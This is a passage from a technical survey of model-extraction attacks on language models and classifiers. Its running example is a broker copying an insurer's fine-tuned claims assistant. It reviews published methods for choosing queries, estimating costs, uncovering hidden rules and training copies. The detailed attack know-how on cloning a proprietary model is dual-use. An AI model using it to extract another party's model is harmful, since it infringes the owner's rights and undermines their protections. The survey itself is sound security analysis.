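Wang and colleagues found a much larger benefit from a shared base, but for image classifiers. Their target models started from ViT-Base, a vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labeled pictures. Rank-4 LoRA adapters turned it into five classifiers, for 200 species of bird (CUBS200), 256 kinds of object (Caltech256), 67 kinds of indoor scene (Indoor67), 101 dishes (Food101) and 102 kinds of flower (Flowers102).

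The imitator knew the class names and could make 10,000 queries. The cross-base copies started from another ViT-Base backbone (vision researchers' term for a base model), which had learned without labels to fill in missing parts of images from the smaller ImageNet-1k. Every copy used a rank-4 adapter.

The main version of StolenLoRA makes its own pictures and sends only the difficult ones to the target.

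1. A language model, GPT-4o mini, writes varied descriptions of each class, specifying the background, angle, lighting and style. An image generator turns them into pictures.
2. The imitator trains a first copy on ten pictures per class, using the class named in each description as the label. This step needs no queries.
3. The imitator generates more pictures. If the copy picks the expected class with at least 95% confidence, the imitator keeps the picture with that label. From the rest, the imitator sends the ones with the lowest confidence to the target.
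4. The copy trains on both groups, while a correction step gradually shifts doubtful labels toward the copy's own predictions. The cycle repeats until the queries run out.

Wang and colleagues compared this method with KnockoffNets, an older method that drew its queries from three million ordinary captioned pictures. They defined success as the copy's accuracy divided by the target's. This ratio ignores the baseline, a flaw discussed in an earlier section, but that matters little here because random guessing would score 1.5% or less.

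| Dataset | Target's accuracy | StolenLoRA, same-base | StolenLoRA, cross-base | KnockoffNets, same-base | KnockoffNets, cross-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBS200 | 88.09% | 83.13% | 56.92% | 80.54% | 7.69% |
| Caltech256 | 94.47% | 94.53% | 68.82% | 90.71% | 43.76% |
| Indoor67 | 85.52% | 96.60% | 76.09% | 92.59% | 48.87% |
| Food101 | 91.07% | 88.47% | 48.90% | 90.62% | 15.89% |
| Flowers102 | 98.66% | 88.65% | 61.99% | 77.28% | 14.35% |

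The abstract misleadingly reports success of up to 96.60% with 10,000 queries, "even in cross-backbone scenarios". The results table lists that figure under the same-base setting, and the highest cross-base figure is 76.09%.

With a shared base, the choice of queries made a fairly small difference on most of the datasets. KnockoffNets came within about four points of StolenLoRA on three of them and beat it on Food101. With a different base, KnockoffNets fell at least 25 points behind on every dataset. This fits the small-change argument, since a copy that already has most of the target's abilities can learn the rest from poorly chosen examples. Even with a shared base, though, a method that generated artificial pictures from scratch got only 0.56% accuracy on the birds, where guessing gets 0.5%. Random inputs are much less useful here than they were for BERT. Krishna and Papernot also contrast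 BERT with earlier work on images in *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?*

The experiment can't show how much of the cross-base loss comes from the mismatch. The second backbone was trained on a smaller collection without labels, and a rank-4 adapter may be too small to turn it into a good bird classifier, regardless of where the adapter's training labels come from. Wang and colleagues don't report the backbone's accuracy after training on the correct labels, which would have given an upper bound for the copies. They also didn't build targets on the second backbone and train copies of them on the first, as the BERT experiments did. The second backbone's weakness can't explain the whole 7.69% result for KnockoffNets, because StolenLoRA got 56.92% from the same backbone, but it could explain much of the remaining gap to 83.13%.

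Wang and colleagues trained copies from a different base model on the target's own training pictures, to match the target as closely as they could. When the target's task was to classify birds or indoor scenes, the copies' predictions differed more from the target's on general pictures than on pictures of the kind it had learned to classify. The researchers attribute this to the difference in base models, but they show no same-base copy for comparison.

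These percentages also don't apply to the insurer's assistant, because they come from classifiers, which pick one label from a list that the imitator already has. The assistant writes letters, and each letter requires hundreds of choices in sequence, where an early difference changes what comes after it.

### Models that write text

Few studies compare same-base and cross-base copies of models that generate text. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, no copy starts from the target's own base. The benchmark uses the Llama pair described earlier and Qwen models with 72 and 7 billion parameters.

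The closest test of the broker's choice comes from *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, in which Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) set out to find which models' answers make the best training data. They collected answers to 100,000 instructions from each of many models and trained five small public models on each set, using text alone. They then used GPT-4 models to judge how often the trained models' answers beat a reference model's. The figures below average the scores from two such tests. Gemma-2-2b-it is Google's instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, so the top-left pair is same-base and the rest are cross-base.

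| Copy's starting model | Answers from Gemma-2-2b-it | Answers from Gemma-2-9b-it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.9 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.2 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | 10.5 | 13.6 |

The three cross-base models all learned more from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. Only Gemma-2-2B did better with answers from its own fine-tuned version. It beat Minitron, a model twice its size, by 2.4 points when both were trained on those answers, but lost by 2.7 when both were trained on the larger Gemma's. A general difference in strength between the two bases can't explain that reversal, which is also well above the variation Xu and colleagues saw when they trained Minitron on different samples of the instructions (scores of 12.5 to 13.4).

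A fifth starting model, labeled Qwen2.5-3B, shows an even larger effect, but this may be due to a labeling error. The copy made from it scored 19.8 on answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, while no other copy scored above 9. The paper reports one of this model's results a second time under the name Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. If that name is right, the copy was already identical to the target before training, and its score doesn't measure copying.

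Not every same-base pair did well. Llama-3.1-8B learned less from its own instruction-tuned version than from nine of the ten other models whose answers it was trained on. But that comparison trains one base model on different targets, whereas an imitator usually has one target and chooses which base model to train. The judges also scored quality, not resemblance to the target, so a faithful copy of a mediocre model would score low.

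Xu and colleagues also tested whether the divergence at the start of training predicts success. They measured the loss of each set of answers under the base model before fine-tuning, as defined earlier for the insurer's copy, and lowered the scores of sets with a high loss. Ranking the sources of answers by a quality score alone gave an average correlation of 0.87 with their actual usefulness. Including the starting loss raised the correlation to 0.89, so compatibility with the base model helped, but far less than the quality of the answers.

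Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, found a stronger effect in models that reason through mathematics problems. Their copies wrote the answers themselves, and the target supplied its probability for each token, which a text-only API would not provide. One 7-billion-parameter copy was trained separately on a target that shared its base and on a 14-billion-parameter target with a different base. The larger target was clearly better at mathematics but produced a much weaker copy. Same-base copies also came close to their targets on programming tests after practicing only mathematics, while cross-base copies gained much less outside mathematics. Weaknesses transferred too. One same-base copy started out better at science than its target and became worse at it after training. These experiments also vary the target, and in the main comparison the targets differ in size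 as well as base.

Learning from a model in the same family may provide part of the benefit of sharing a base model. In *CompassOPD* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters was trained on targets from two models that did not share its base. It kept improving when it learned from a much larger Qwen3 model, but soon stopped improving when it learned from a model in the newer Qwen3.5 family.

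Narrow habits can transfer between models that don't share a base. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) planted odd behaviors in language models, then trained models of a different architecture on those models' answers. The copies showed the behavior about as often as the originals, though the researchers had picked the point in training where the rates matched. A house style or a fixed disclaimer might therefore transfer to a different base more easily than the insurer's judgment about slow leaks.

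The broker doesn't have to choose a starting model in advance. The insurer can charge for queries or cut them off, but the broker can use the same stored answers to train several models. It can train one copy from the insurer's base model and another from the strongest model available, test both on a few hundred claims held back from training, and keep the better one.

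## Where the prompts come from and how many are needed

The copy learns about the insurer's assistant only from the assistant's answers to the broker's prompts, whichever base model the broker uses. If no prompt mentions a leaking dishwasher hose, the copy will handle a claim for one much as the base model would, or by analogy with burst pipes. The broker doesn't have to know the right answers, because the assistant supplies them, but finding enough realistic claims can take more effort than sending them, since a large number are needed.

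### Prompts that already exist

Public task datasets are the easiest prompts to get. Researchers publish them to train and test models, usually with correct answers attached, and an imitator can keep the questions and replace the answers with the target's. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses 5,231 word problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics. These datasets are free to download, but each covers only the task its makers had in mind. The broker could use a public set of insurance questions, such as what contents cover includes, to learn how the assistant explains a policy and in what tone. But the set would contain few claims with dates, causes and amounts, so the assistant's answers would rarely reveal the $5,000 limit for water damage.

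Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *MeaeQ*, measured how much this kind of mismatch can reduce a copy's agreement with its target. Their target was a BERT-base model fine-tuned to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and their copies also started from BERT-base. They drew random queries from Wikipedia, from SST-2 (short sentences about films) and from the target's own training reviews. The figures are average rates of agreement with the target over ten runs.

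| Source of the queries | 120 queries | 200 | 320 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 53.4% | 59.8% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 66.8% |
| SST-2 | 70.8% | 72.3% | 76.5% | 78.9% | 77.4% |
| The target's training reviews | 75.5% | 80.0% | 84.7% | 84.8% | 85.6% |

The target has two possible answers, so a copy that always gave the same one would agree with it about half the time. Copies trained on 120 sentences about films agreed with the target more often than copies trained on 800 Wikipedia sentences. The last row is closer to an upper limit than to a realistic option, because an imitator rarely has the target's own training data. Irrelevant text can still work in large quantities, as it did when Krishna and colleagues sent 67,349 Wikipedia sentences to a similar classifier.

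Conversations between real people and chatbots are another source. Researchers have published large collections of them, and companies can buy more. These conversations include typing errors, missing facts and messages with two questions, which invented prompts tend not to have. But most of the conversations were with a general-purpose assistant. If one in 2,000 concerned a home insurance claim, a million conversations would give the broker 500 usable prompts.

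The broker's own files are better, because they come from the customers the copy will serve. But they cover only the business the broker has already done. A broker who has never insured a shop has no shop claims to send, and would have to buy some or invent them. Real files also contain names and addresses, which the broker would need to remove before training on the files.

### Prompts written by a language model

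An imitator who has only a few examples can ask a language model to write more. *Self-Instruct* (2022) describes the best-known procedure.

1. People write a small set of varied tasks, called seeds.
2. A program shows a few of them to a language model and asks for new tasks in the same format.
3. The program discards new tasks that are too similar to those already in the pool and adds the rest.
4. The program repeats the process, now drawing its examples from the larger pool.

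The original set had 175 seeds, 25 of them classification tasks. The paper recommends making the seeds as varied as possible, because they determine how varied the generated tasks will be. *REFINE-AF* (2025), which produced 15,000 instructions with a prompt of this type, reports that the data for Stanford's Alpaca model came from a pipeline based on Self-Instruct.

Discarded tasks also cost money if the model that writes them is billed by the token. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) relaxed the similarity rule and controlled variety in another way. It needed 36% fewer calls to collect 10,000 usable instructions, which cut the cost of each by about the same proportion. The saving grew with the size of the collection, as one would expect, because the similarity rule requires a new task to differ from everything already in the pool, and that gets harder as the pool fills up.

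The broker could write 40 sample claims and have a free public model expand them to 20,000 without using any queries to the insurer's assistant. But if all 40 samples concern houses, the model will seldom write a claim about a houseboat. The invented claims may also all state the cause, date and amount, while real customers often leave one out. A copy trained only on complete claims might never learn when the assistant asks for more information.

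*Magpie* (2024) uses no seeds. When someone types a question to a chat model, the software places a marker before it that opens the user's turn and another after it that opens the model's turn. Magpie gives the model only the first marker, and the model continues the text by writing a question that a user might ask. Magpie then submits that question as usual and collects the answer.

Most chat services add the markers themselves, so the broker probably couldn't do this with the insurer's assistant. It could instead use any public chat model, starting with an instruction that the conversation is about home insurance. Without that instruction, most of the questions would be about cooking, programming and travel, and the insurer's fine-tuning may not have changed any of those answers. The instruction would produce questions based on the public model's predictions of what customers ask. Either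 set of questions would miss an exclusion that only this insurer applies, unless a question happened to touch on it.

### Following up the target's answers

Unlike Self-Instruct and Magpie, *MapSteal* (Li, Zhang and Dong, 2026) uses the target's answers to decide what to ask next. It starts from a few dozen "root" questions about a subject and stores each question as a record with five fields. For a medical question, the fields could be the disease, an aspect of it (such as symptoms), a condition (such as old age), the exact information wanted, and the decision that information is meant to inform.

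1. The program sends a question, and the target returns an answer, an explanation and several proposals for further questions.
2. Each proposal changes the record in one of four ways. It moves to a new subject, a new aspect of the same subject or a new condition, or it asks for different information under the same condition.
3. The program removes invalid proposals and exact duplicates, then turns the others into questions when their turn comes.
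4. It always continues from the root with the fewest follow-up questions so far, so that no single root uses up the budget.

One root question was about the symptoms and early treatment of appendicitis. One branch narrowed it to elderly patients, then to those with cognitive impairment. Another narrowed it to patients with a penicillin allergy, then to those also allergic to a second group of antibiotics.

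Exceptions to an insurance policy have a similar structure. The broker could ask about a burst pipe, then one in an empty house, then one in a house that had been empty for 40 days. But the insurer's assistant writes letters and might not propose follow-up questions in the required format. A public model could read each letter and suggest them instead, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

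The researchers tested the method with GPT-4.1 as the target and Qwen3.5 models as the copies, so the copies and the target had different base models. They used up to 500 question-and-answer pairs. The 4-billion-parameter copy's average accuracy on three medical tests was 45.2% before training, 47.3% after 40 pairs and 48.9% after 500. More than half of the gain came from the first 40 pairs, which the researchers had collected before the exploration began.

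Exploring beyond the root questions did not always help. In several other subjects, Li and colleagues compared a copy trained on all 500 pairs with one trained only on the answers to the root questions. The extra pairs raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points in cybersecurity, made little clear difference in chemistry or business, and lowered accuracy in law by 2.35 points (95% interval 1.14 to 3.57). In computer science, training on the answers to 46 root questions raised the score by 5.57 points, and adding the other pairs lowered it by 0.57.

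The reason for the decline in law scores is unknown because nobody checked whether GPT-4.1's legal answers were correct. If some were wrong, the copy may have matched its target more closely while doing worse on the exam. The tests measured only correct answers, so they can't show whether this happened.

More varied questions did not necessarily produce a better copy either. Questions from a simpler version of the method covered 231 medical subjects, compared with 147 for the full version, and only 8.5% were near-duplicates, compared with 30.8%. The resulting copy still scored 1.17 points lower. But each version produced only one set of questions, so part of that small difference could be due to chance.

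### Why coverage matters

An imitator usually tests a copy on prompts like those used to train it, but customers may send different kinds. An inequality bounds how much worse the copy can do on the customers' prompts.

Let $P_{\text{query}}$ be the distribution from which the broker draws prompts, and $P_{\text{use}}$ the distribution of prompts that the copy will receive in use. For each prompt $x$, let $d(x)$ be the probability that the copy and the target disagree. Then

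$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[d] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{query}}[d] = \sum_x \big(P_{\text{use}}(x) - P_{\text{query}}(x)\big)\, d(x) \;\le \sum_{x:\,P_{\text{use}}(x) > P_{\text{query}}(x)} \big(P_{\text{use}}(x) - P_{\text{query}}(x)\big).$$

The inequality holds because dropping the negative terms can only raise the sum, and so can replacing $d(x)$ by 1, its largest possible value. The expression on the right is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no prompts in common. So

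$$\text{disagreement in use} \;\le\; \text{disagreement on the queried distribution} + \text{total variation distance}.$$

If the copy disagrees with the assistant on 5% of new claims of the kind the broker queried, and the distance is 0.3, the guarantee is only that they disagree on at most 35% of the claims that come up in use.

The distance would be 0.3 if the broker queried only home claims and 30% of the claims in use came from shops. If the copy mishandled every shop claim, disagreement would be $0.7 \times 5\% + 30\% = 33.5\%$, close to the limit. If it did as well on shop claims as on home claims, disagreement would stay at 5%. The broker can't tell which is true without sending some shop claims to the assistant.

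Copies often do much better than this guarantee. Wikipedia sentences and film reviews have almost no exact texts in common, so the distance between them is close to 1 and the inequality allows the copy and the original to disagree completely on reviews. Yet Krishna and colleagues' copies learned a great deal about reviews from Wikipedia, and something even from random words. The copies generalized, but training on those queries could not guarantee it. Generalization is least likely for an arbitrary house rule, because however well a copy handles home claims, it can't infer from them that this insurer refers every shop claim on a Friday.

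### Choosing which prompts to send

An imitator with more prompts than queries has to choose which prompts to send. Choosing at random can work badly when most of the prompts are irrelevant. When Dai and colleagues sent random Wikipedia sentences to a hate-speech detector, it returned one label up to 30 times as often as the other. A copy trained on such data can reach a low loss by always giving the more common label.

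The MeaeQ method selects queries from Wikipedia in two steps. It first uses a public model, which estimates the probability that one sentence follows from another, to compare each Wikipedia sentence with a short description of the task, such as "This is a movie review." It keeps only the sentences given a probability of at least 95%. It then converts these sentences to vectors, groups them into as many clusters as there are queries, and sends the sentence closest to the center of each cluster. The filter makes the queries relevant, and the clustering keeps the imitator from paying for near-duplicates.

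With 191 queries to the hate-speech detector, same-base copies trained on random sentences agreed with the target 45.2% of the time, while MeaeQ's copies agreed 75.8% of the time. With 574 queries, the figures were 47.7% and 81.0%. MeaeQ's advantage was smaller for a model that sorts news stories by topic (81.9% against 75.9% for random sentences, with 360 queries), probably because much of Wikipedia already reads like news. Clustering also mattered less as the number of queries grew, since an imitator who sends nearly the whole pool has little left to choose.

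Good queries were especially useful when the target and the copy had different architectures. Dai and colleagues tried every pairing of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on the hate-speech task. The older methods worked well only when the two architectures matched, while MeaeQ worked well for all the pairings. StolenLoRA showed a similar pattern with images, where poorly chosen queries hurt the copy far more if its base differed from the target's. If this also holds for models that write letters, a broker who knows the insurer's base can be less careful about choosing claims.

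In one test, the target was ChatGPT, instructed to act as a hate-speech detector, and the copies started from a different base model. With about 1,531 queries, MeaeQ's best copy agreed with ChatGPT 85.4% of the time, compared with 59.8% for a copy trained from the same starting model on random queries. Both figures are the best of ten runs, so a typical run would have done worse.

Each of these targets returns a single label. The broker could still use both steps to reduce 50,000 old files to 2,000 varied water claims, but there is no evidence yet that this helps with letters.

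Another approach is to send the target the prompts on which the copy does worst. Hasan tested this on models that write text, using the cross-base Qwen pair described earlier. One strategy, stratified sampling, drew prompts at random while keeping each category's share fixed. The others trained a preliminary copy on 500 answers, then chose the prompts on which its answers differed most from the target's, either overall or within each category. The scores are average similarities to the target's answers on new prompts. The untouched model scored 0.788.

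| Queries | Stratified random | Most disagreement overall | Most disagreement in each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.8338 | 0.8362 | – |
| 1,000 | 0.8451 | 0.8449 | 0.8455 |
| 2,000 | 0.8533 | 0.8515 | 0.8511 |
| 4,000 | 0.8625 | 0.8597 | 0.8615 |

Hasan concludes that disagreement did not consistently beat random sampling. The training set contained only 4,000 prompts, so every strategy should have selected the same ones at the 4,000-prompt budget in the last row. The scores in that row still differ by up to 0.0028, presumably because of chance differences between training runs. The gaps at smaller budgets are no larger, so a more cautious conclusion is that the experiment found no detectable difference between the strategies.

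Choosing prompts by disagreement also has a practical problem, because the imitator can measure how much the copy disagrees with the target only after paying for the target's answer. An imitator on a tight budget would have to estimate the disagreement without querying the target, for example from how uncertain the copy is. Dai and colleagues tested an older method of this kind, which did better than random sampling in most of their tests but usually worse than MeaeQ.

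A copy's mistakes may also be a poor guide to what it doesn't know. Li and colleagues reworded 179 medical questions that an untrained Qwen3.5-4B had answered wrongly. The model then got 129 (72%) right, so most of its errors depended on the wording. An imitator who collected more training data on each of those topics would have used many queries on things the model already knew. EvoKD, a method that writes new questions based on the copy's errors, gave unstable results in their comparison. Its three runs with the smallest Qwen3.5 model scored 31.2%, 44.8% and 45.6% on a medical test where the untrained model scored 45.8%.

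Feedback from the copy can still be useful. QEDKS, another method that uses the copy's answers, came within about one percentage point of MapSteal on the medical average for the 4-billion-parameter copy, at roughly a quarter of the price. MapSteal's developers ran these comparisons, so the rival methods may not have performed as well as they could.

The safest plan for the broker is to list the types of claim the copy will have to handle, estimate how common each is, and sample from every type, with extra claims for rare types where a mistake would be expensive.

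### Asking the same question again

Much of the literature uses only a query budget, as Zhao and colleagues do in their definition of model extraction, and assumes one call per prompt. Libon and colleagues add a data budget, which limits the number of distinct prompts, because the two numbers have different constraints. Money, rate limits and monitoring restrict the number of calls, while the difficulty of writing good prompts restricts the number of distinct prompts. An imitator with fewer calls than prompts must leave some prompts out, while one with more calls than prompts can repeat some.

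Libon and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the mathematical reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was built on a different base model. They checked each answer against the correct one in GSM8K and, if it was wrong, asked the question up to two more times. Under ordinary sampling, these retries made almost no difference to the copy's accuracy.

The extra calls mattered much more when the target used a defense that deliberately corrupts its answers to make them worse training data. After the researchers removed obvious repetitions from the text, making twice as many calls as prompts brought the copy's accuracy almost back to its level without the defense, though only at the three mildest settings. Repeating prompts made little difference when the total number of calls stayed equal to the number of prompts, so that each repeat replaced a new question.

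A small calculation shows why new prompts are usually the better purchase. Suppose the broker wants to estimate how often the assistant approves a certain type of claim, using $D$ different claims with $m$ answers to each. Approval rates vary between claims, with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and the answers to any one claim vary by chance, with average variance $\sigma_w^2$. The variance of the estimate is

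$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Dm}.$$

The second term depends only on the total number of queries, $Dm$. The first term falls only when the broker adds new claims. If the assistant approves half of the claims 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, then $\sigma_b^2 = 0.16$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 0.09$.

| Different claims | Answers to each | Total queries | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
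| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 1.3 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.7 points |

For the same price, sending new claims always works at least as well as repeating old ones. Repeating is useful when the broker has run out of good claims, when the answers are noisy or corrupted, or when the broker needs to know how consistently the assistant decides one particular case. It is useless if the service always returns the same answer to the same text.

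Changing a detail of an old claim is often better than sending the same claim again. If the broker raises the amount of a water claim from $4,900 to $5,100 and changes nothing else, a different decision indicates that the limit lies between those amounts. Sending the $4,900 version five times would never reveal this. Edits like this supply more prompts with very little work, but they cover only the situations described in the original claims.

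### What 20,000 queries cost

Suppose the broker sends 20,000 claims of 300 tokens each and gets back letters of 700 tokens. That makes 6 million input tokens and 14 million output tokens. At $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the bill is

$$6 \times \$1 + 14 \times \$5 = \$76.$$

The letters account for $70 of it, so longer answers raise the cost much faster than longer claims do.

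Prices in recent experiments give similar totals. Li and colleagues recorded GPT-4.1 prices of $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, which would bring the total to $124. *SeDi-Instruct* used an older OpenAI model at $1.50 per million tokens, so the total would be $30 if that rate covered both input and output. Even at ten times the prices in the broker's example, the total would be $760.

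The method of choosing questions can affect the cost more than the choice of service. In medicine, MapSteal sent about 2,600 input tokens per question because each call included the current record and a list of earlier directions. Its 495 usable pairs cost $5.10, about one cent each. At that rate, 20,000 pairs would cost about $206. Pairs in QEDKS cost about a quarter of a cent each.

However, the insurer's customers pay for a claims service, so it could charge by the letter instead of by the token. At $1 per letter, the broker's 20,000 queries would cost $20,000. Writing the prompts could cost even more. If an employee spent five minutes inventing each claim, 20,000 claims would take about 1,670 hours. Training the copy is cheap by comparison, at least on a small dataset. Li and colleagues trained an adapter for the 4-billion-parameter model on about 500 pairs in 20 to 26 minutes, using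 one graphics processor.

### Why rare rules are expensive

The cost per query can be tiny while the cost of finding everything is large. Suppose the insurer's assistant has learned 5,000 separate rules, and each answer reveals one of them at random, with equal probability. After $n$ queries, the expected share of rules that the broker has seen at least once is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{5000}\right)^n.$$

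It reaches one half after about 3,470 queries. To see every rule, the broker needs on average

$$5000\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac{1}{5000}\right) \approx 45{,}500$$

queries. Statisticians call this the coupon collector's problem, after someone who buys cereal boxes to complete a set of coupons. Near the end, almost every answer repeats a rule that the broker has already seen, and the last rule alone takes 5,000 queries on average. The broker's 20,000 queries would miss about 92 of the rules.

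The broker needs about 23,000 queries to see 99% of the rules at least once. The copy may not learn a rule from a single example, and seeing 99% of the rules at least five times takes about 58,000 queries.

Some real rules apply more often than others, which makes the problem worse. Water claims above $5,000 make up 3% of the insurer's claims, so 20,000 randomly chosen claims would include about 600 of them. If a rule applies to one claim in 50,000, there is a 67% chance that the same sample would include no claims it applies to.

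At 0.38 cents per query, even 45,500 queries cost only about $173. It is harder to get 45,500 claims varied enough to trigger the rules. If the broker already had a list of 5,000 topics, one for each rule, it would need only 5,000 queries, about a ninth as many as with random claims. For instance, it could get the names of 1,000 local repair firms from a business directory and ask about each. But no directory lists the insurer's unpublished exceptions. MapSteal-style exploration, which keeps adding conditions to a known case, could help find them, but nobody has tested it on a model with secret rules.

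### Budgets in published experiments

Published experiments use between 120 and nearly half a million queries, but these numbers are hard to compare. A classifier returns only a label for each query, while a model that writes letters returns hundreds of tokens for the copy to learn from. A thousand letters of 700 tokens contain more text written by the target than all 392,702 labels in Krishna and colleagues' largest standard experiment. Some of the numbers were also set for convenience, not as the amount a good copy needs. Liu and colleagues, for example, gave all six of their methods the same number of queries to compare them fairly.

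The language experiments in the table that start from the target's own base model use either small classifiers or general instruction-following models. None of the experiments in the table copies a narrow, secretly fine-tuned assistant by training that assistant's own base model.

| Experiment | Target and copy | Queries | Bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, main tests | BERT-base classifiers; BERT-base | 120–960 | Same-base |
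| Dai and colleagues, ChatGPT test | ChatGPT; GPT-2 and RoBERTa models | About 1,531 | Cross-base |
| Li and colleagues (MapSteal) | GPT-4.1; Qwen3.5 models | 500 | Cross-base |
| Hasan | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct; Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 500–4,000 | Cross-base, same family |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct; Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,000 | Cross-base |
| Libon and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B; Llama-3.2-3B | 5,231–20,924, on at most 5,231 prompts | Cross-base |
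| Wang and colleagues (StolenLoRA) | Image classifiers; ViT-Base | 10,000 | Both |
| Krishna and colleagues | BERT models; BERT models and XLNet | 9,427–471,350 | Both |
| Xu and colleagues | Many instruction-tuned models; five small public models | 100,000 per target | Both |

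## What the outputs reveal and how a copy is trained on them

What the broker learns from a query depends on what the API returns. If the insurer's service returned only a decision (pay, refuse or refer), each answer would carry at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits. APIs can return five kinds of output, listed here roughly from least to most informative.

1. A class label gives the decision and nothing else.
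2. Sampled text is one letter drawn from the many that the assistant could have written.
3. Text with reasoning also shows how the assistant got from the claim to the decision.
4. The top few token probabilities show the likeliest alternatives at each position. When Liang and colleagues, whose method appears below, queried GPT-3.5-turbo, its API gave at most five.
5. Full probabilities cover every token in the vocabulary.

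The order can change with the task, since a page of working may teach a copy more than exact probabilities for a one-word answer. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, measured how much the working helps. The test was cross-base: the target was Qwen3-14B, and the copies started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model in the same family. A copy trained on full answers to 10,000 prompts solved 67.8% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while one trained on only the final answers solved 31.4%. The score on programming problems did not fall, probably because a program already contains its own working. Part of the drop in mathematics may occur because a model trained on bare answers learns to reply without working anything out.

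### One token, with and without probabilities

Suppose that at some point in a letter the assistant's next word is "approve" with probability 0.6. A broker who sees only text can estimate this by asking $n$ times and counting. The standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / n}$, and getting it down to 0.05 takes

$$n = \frac{0.24}{0.05^2} = 96$$

samples. An API that returns soft labels (the target's probabilities) gives the 0.6 in one call.

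The difference is larger later in the letter, because all 96 samples must share the same preceding text. If the assistant picks its most likely token 98% of the time at each position, about 36% of its letters will share the same first 50 tokens, and under 2% will share the same first 200. The broker would need about 264 calls to get 96 samples after 50 tokens and about 5,500 after 200, while soft labels cover every position in a letter at once.

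The broker doesn't need a separate estimate for each position to train a copy. Training on one answer to each of 96 different burst-pipe claims can pool the information in those answers. This may be why Krishna and colleagues' same-base BERT classifiers lost less than one percentage point when trained on labels alone, with tens or hundreds of thousands of queries.

### Training on the answers

The standard way to train on text is supervised fine-tuning with the loss given earlier, computed only on the answer tokens. Researchers call this sequence-level distillation, after a 2016 paper by Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush. It is simple and stable, and the imitator can reuse the stored answers any number of times.

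The main weakness of this training is exposure bias. During training, the copy predicts each token of a letter from the assistant's earlier tokens, but in use it has to continue from its own. If it writes "your policy excludes" where the assistant would have written "your policy covers", the training letters contain no example of recovering from that mistake, and the copy may defend the wrong decision in the rest of the letter. A copy that makes such a mistake at one token in 1,000 makes at least one in about half of all 700-token letters.

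*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second weakness of fine-tuning, that it provides examples to imitate but none to avoid. A copy can also pick up the target's phrases without its quality. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on answers from GPT-5-Chat, a cross-base pair. A judge model scored the fine-tuned copy lower than a copy trained by their own method, even though the fine-tuned copy shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat.

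These problems may be milder when the copy and a lightly fine-tuned target share a base model, because the copy's sentences resemble the target's even before training. None of the experiments on generated text in the rest of this section tests that case.

### LoRD

*"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes LoRD, a method that works in rounds. The copy learns from its own attempts as well as the stored answers, to try to get more out of each answer.

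1. The imitator sends each prompt $x$ to the target once and stores the answer $y_T$.
2. The copy writes two candidate answers to each prompt.
3. As training continues in the next round, the program measures how much the log-probability of each candidate has changed since the end of the previous round.
4. The candidate that gained more (or lost less) becomes the preferred answer $y^+$, and the other becomes the rejected answer $y^-$. If the copy gives $y^+$ a probability below 0.8 and its log-probability has fallen by more than 0.1, $y_T$ takes its place.
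5. An update makes $y^+$ and $y_T$ more likely and $y^-$ less likely. The copy then writes new candidates.

The target never sees the candidates. Its stored answers pull the copy in some direction, and LoRD assumes that the candidate which benefits more from this pull is the one closer to the target's behavior. The loss for one prompt, before a final step that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, is

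$$-\log \frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p(y^- \mid x)} \;-\; \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\log \frac{p(y_T \mid x)}{p(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

The first term resembles a policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning technique that makes rewarded outputs more likely, but it uses the preference between candidates in place of a reward. The second term keeps the copy close to the target's actual answer, and the clip limits this term's influence. When Liang and colleagues removed the second term, training did not converge.

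In the main experiments, the target was GPT-3.5-turbo and the copy started from Llama3-8B, so the two had different base models. The table gives averages over five runs. BLEU-4 and Rouge-L measure overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Queries | Target | Untouched | Fine-tuning | LoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English (BLEU-4) | 16 | 37.7 | 13.0 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
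| Finnish to English (BLEU-4) | 16 | 25.2 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 19.6 |
| PIQA, everyday physics (accuracy) | 64 | 82.8% | 62.2% | 76.0% | 78.5% |
| CommonGen, sentences from given words (BLEU-4) | 64 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| TLDR, summaries (Rouge-L) | 64 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 18.9 | 18.0 |

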